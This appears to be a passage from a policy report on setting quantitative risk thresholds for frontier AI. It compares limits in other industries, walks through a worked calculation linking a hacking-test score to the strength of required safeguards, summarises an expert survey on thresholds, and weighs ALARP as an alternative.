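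Limits also differ in what they cover. The Czech limit applies to each facility, so a country with 1,000 hazardous facilities that each just meet it would face a total risk of 1 in 10 million per year. Some limits may also be unrealistic, as Anderson-Samways and colleagues suspect the Czech one is. The range of six orders of magnitude therefore mostly reflects different decisions about values and scope. Better research on AI wouldn't narrow it, and adopting another industry's limit would also mean adopting the decisions behind it.

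A regulator would have to make the same decisions about scope for AI. If five developers each have four models in use, and each model is allowed a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the total could reach 1 in 500. Separate limits for different kinds of accident add up in a similar way. Koessler and colleagues note that US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three causes: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. A regulator would also have to choose the period, since an estimate covering only 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build.

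### Absolute and relative limits

Anthropic had tentatively placed its fourth safety level at the point where AI becomes the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite an estimate that, without help from AI, the yearly chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people is above 1%. AI could therefore add another percentage point to that yearly chance before the highest level of protection applied. That increase is 100 times the most lenient limit in their range.

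They also object that such a limit depends on the risk without AI. If that risk rose to 10%, so would the threshold for AI. A company could also choose whichever estimate of the existing risk suited it. They therefore want limits in absolute terms, such as an additional 0.01 percentage points per year. Koessler and colleagues agree, because the same percentage rise means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

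A relative limit can still be strict if the permitted share is small. The forum post *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, which collects limits from several fields, describes a US nuclear safety goal that a power station should add less than 0.1% to people's existing risk of early death or cancer. Applied to a 1% risk of biological attack, that share would be 1 in 100,000 per year, well within the range from other industries. But the limit would still be only as reliable as the estimate of the existing risk.

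### Turning a limit into tests and safeguards

An engineer can't check a model against a figure such as 1 in 100,000 without knowing which test results correspond to that figure. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written for the organisation SaferAI, proposes a way to connect the two. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, which is the level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then chooses a key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must meet a corresponding standard. If they can't, development has to stop until they do.

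Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional rule for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. If a model scores 60%, the developer must protect it from theft at security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in economic damage below 1%. (They wrote "below $500M", but apparently meant "above".) They don't calculate how these numbers depend on each other, so the following example shows the calculation with invented figures.

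Take the earlier developer with 100 simulated company networks and 500 criminal attempts a year, and assume again that real networks are equally vulnerable. Let s be the share of networks the model breaks into, c the share of attempts that the safeguards stop, and d the share of successful break-ins that cause more than $500 million in damage. The expected number of such disasters per year is

500 × s × (1 − c) × d

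For rare events this is nearly the same as the yearly probability. To keep it at or below 1%, the safeguards must stop at least

c = 1 − 0.01 / (500 × s × d)

| Networks broken into | Yearly risk without safeguards, if d is 1 in 10,000 | Attempts the safeguards must stop | Attempts they must stop if d is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 1% | None | 90% |
| 40 of 100 | 2% | 50% | 95% |
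| 60 of 100 | 3% | 67% | 97% |
| 80 of 100 | 4% | 75% | 98% |

A common risk threshold gives the developer a reason for its capability threshold. For example, the developer would need further safeguards before selling a model that can break into more than 20 networks. The required safeguards become stricter as the model becomes more capable, so the risk stays the same.

The last column shows the method's weakness. The developer can measure how often its model breaks in and how often its safeguards work, but it has to guess how many break-ins become disasters. If the guess is ten times too low, a model that seemed to need no safeguards needs ones that stop 90% of attempts. Campos and colleagues suggest asking panels of experts questions such as which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise the chance of criminals getting malicious software into a large listed company by 10 percentage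 points. They acknowledge that current methods can't rigorously show that the safeguards keep risk within the tolerance. Even so, a critic who saw the calculation could challenge the guess directly, which they can't do if the developer publishes only the test score at which it will act.

Campos and colleagues also treat the risk tolerance as a budget that covers all of a model's dangerous abilities. A developer that wants a better programming model could allot more of the total risk to cyberattacks, but would then have to allot less to biological weapons. They recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, because a developer with a finished model and a release date has more reason to relax the limits.

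Where the amount of harm is hard to quantify, they would accept a threshold that sets a numerical probability for a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit is far more lenient than any in the table for 1,000 deaths, but the comparison isn't exact, since damaging a power station might not kill anyone.

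### What the experts agreed on

In autumn 2024, researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed a wider group of experts (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Of the 379 experts they invited, 166 took part. The respondents came in fairly similar numbers from universities, governments, companies and civil society, and almost half worked in the United States or Britain. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

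| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether an AI system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| There is a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
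| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| Risk thresholds shouldn't be a strict rule for release, because estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |

The respondents broadly shared Koessler's view that risk thresholds should inform decisions, but they were split on whether to make them binding. They were less enthusiastic about her main proposal, to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Respondents from private companies were neutral about it on average (−0.08), while the others mildly supported it (0.70).

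Respondents supported basing risk thresholds on those of other industries (0.61), but agreed slightly more strongly that such thresholds may not apply to AI (0.82). These answers are hard to reconcile. Respondents may have seen other industries' thresholds as a starting point, or simply found each statement reasonable on its own.

The OECD also ran a public consultation with six open questions, which drew only 45 participants. Thirteen of them discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm. One objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Others suggested thresholds based on how autonomous a system is, where people use it or how many users it has.

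The survey is better evidence of what specialists believe than of whether thresholds would work. Schuett and colleagues didn't directly ask whether thresholds are suitable, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. Schuett had also co-written the case for risk thresholds. Only about 115 people answered the later questions, and those who disliked the idea of thresholds may have been more likely to drop out.

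### Who should set the level

Respondents clearly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), even as a temporary arrangement until governments take over (−1.03). They mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), and were neutral about governments setting outer limits within which companies set their own thresholds (−0.03). They preferred a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

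That preference is compatible with giving a government the final decision. A panel can recommend a risk threshold of 1 in 100,000, but without legal powers it can't make a developer comply. Some respondents worried that members of the public would lack the technical background to contribute to a panel, which could let the companies' experts dominate the discussion.

Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the risk tolerance through a democratically legitimate process. Until then, they want developers to publish their own, consult the public and justify any large departure from other industries' norms. None of the five companies covered by Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) had started this consultation by mid-2025, and each scored 0% for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators about its tolerance.

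Practice in older industries supports the case for a regulator. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies must prove they meet it. The levels vary between countries. They report that American reactors must keep the yearly risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000, and that the French limit is ten times stricter. But every operator in a country faces the same rules, which isn't true of AI developers.

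Behrens and Özcan also observe that such rules often arrive late. The United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams only in 1978, after several had failed. Waiting for an AI disaster would give a government better data for setting its threshold, but the threshold is supposed to prevent such disasters.

Anderson-Samways and colleagues would accept a common standard from either a government agency or the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. An industry body could probably act sooner and knows the technology well. However, its members would bear the burden of a strict limit while outsiders received most of the benefit, the same conflict of interest that led Abrahamsen and Aven to prefer the authorities in Norway. A common industry limit would stop developers from arguing that their competitors follow weaker rules, but only among companies that joined.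 A national limit would have the same gap for foreign companies. Respondents to the Oxford survey wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonised (1.14), but that requires governments to agree on the same value judgements.

### Could ALARP work instead?

Without an agreed limit, a regulator could apply ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") and require developers to adopt every safeguard whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In most cases this avoids the question of how much risk is acceptable, but several steps need information that doesn't yet exist for frontier AI.

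| Step | Can a developer do it now? |
|---|---|
| Follow good practice | Partly. Many developers use filters and restrict access, but experts don't agree on which safeguards are adequate |
| List further safeguards | Yes, for known risks |
| Work out what each one costs | Yes, but a regulator would have little independent data to check the answer |
| Work out how much harm each one prevents | Only partly. Testers can count blocked attacks, but not catastrophes avoided |
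| Put a value on the harm | For deaths, yes. For losing control of an AI system, there is no accepted value |
| Apply a disproportion factor | Only by borrowing one from another industry |
| Check that the risk isn't intolerable | No, because there is neither an agreed limit nor a reliable estimate |

Good practice is the most serious gap, because British inspectors use it to settle most cases without calculation. Respondents to the Schuett survey agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13). A regulator could start with a short list of measures that several developers already use. This would bring careless companies up to the ordinary standard, but wouldn't show whether that standard is good enough.

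Without good practice to follow, the developer has to compare costs and benefits directly. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million a year and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that kills 1,000 people. At £2 million per death, the catastrophe costs £2 billion. If its yearly probability is 1 in 100, halving the risk is worth £10 million a year, and the developer must adopt the safeguard. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the benefit is only £100,000 a year, and the developer could refuse even with a disproportion factor of 10. Nobody can currently say which probability is closer to the truth.

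The calculation is more useful in reverse. With a factor of 10, the developer may refuse this safeguard only if the yearly probability is below

£10 million / (10 × 0.5 × £2 billion) = 1 in 1,000

The regulator can then ask the developer to show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, which is easier than estimating it exactly. Under the British rule on the burden of proof, a developer that couldn't show this would have to adopt the safeguard. The threshold is lower for larger disasters. For one that kills a million people, the developer would have to show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000,000, and no existing method could support that claim.

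Regulators can also use ALARP to rank safeguards without estimating the total risk. If one filter stops 60% of dangerous requests for £2 million and another stops 50% of them for £5 million, and the requests they stop are equally dangerous, the first is the better choice whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. A regulator could therefore begin with comparisons like this, and ask why a developer hasn't adopted a cheap safeguard that its competitors use.

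Koessler and colleagues note that critics call ALARP vague and say it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. For the most dangerous models, it could also be too permissive. Campos and colleagues point out that developers have few safeguards against the most consequential risks, and that methods for proving a highly capable model safe don't yet exist. If no effective safeguard is available at a reasonable cost, the cost test alone allows the developer to carry on. HSE avoids this problem by setting an upper limit on risk, above which cost hardly matters. Respondents to the Oxford survey supported the same combination: a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and ALARP in between (0.90).

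Someone would still have to choose the upper limit, but it only has to rule out risks so high that no saving could justify them. People who disagree about whether a risk of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million is acceptable may well agree that 1 in 100 is too high.
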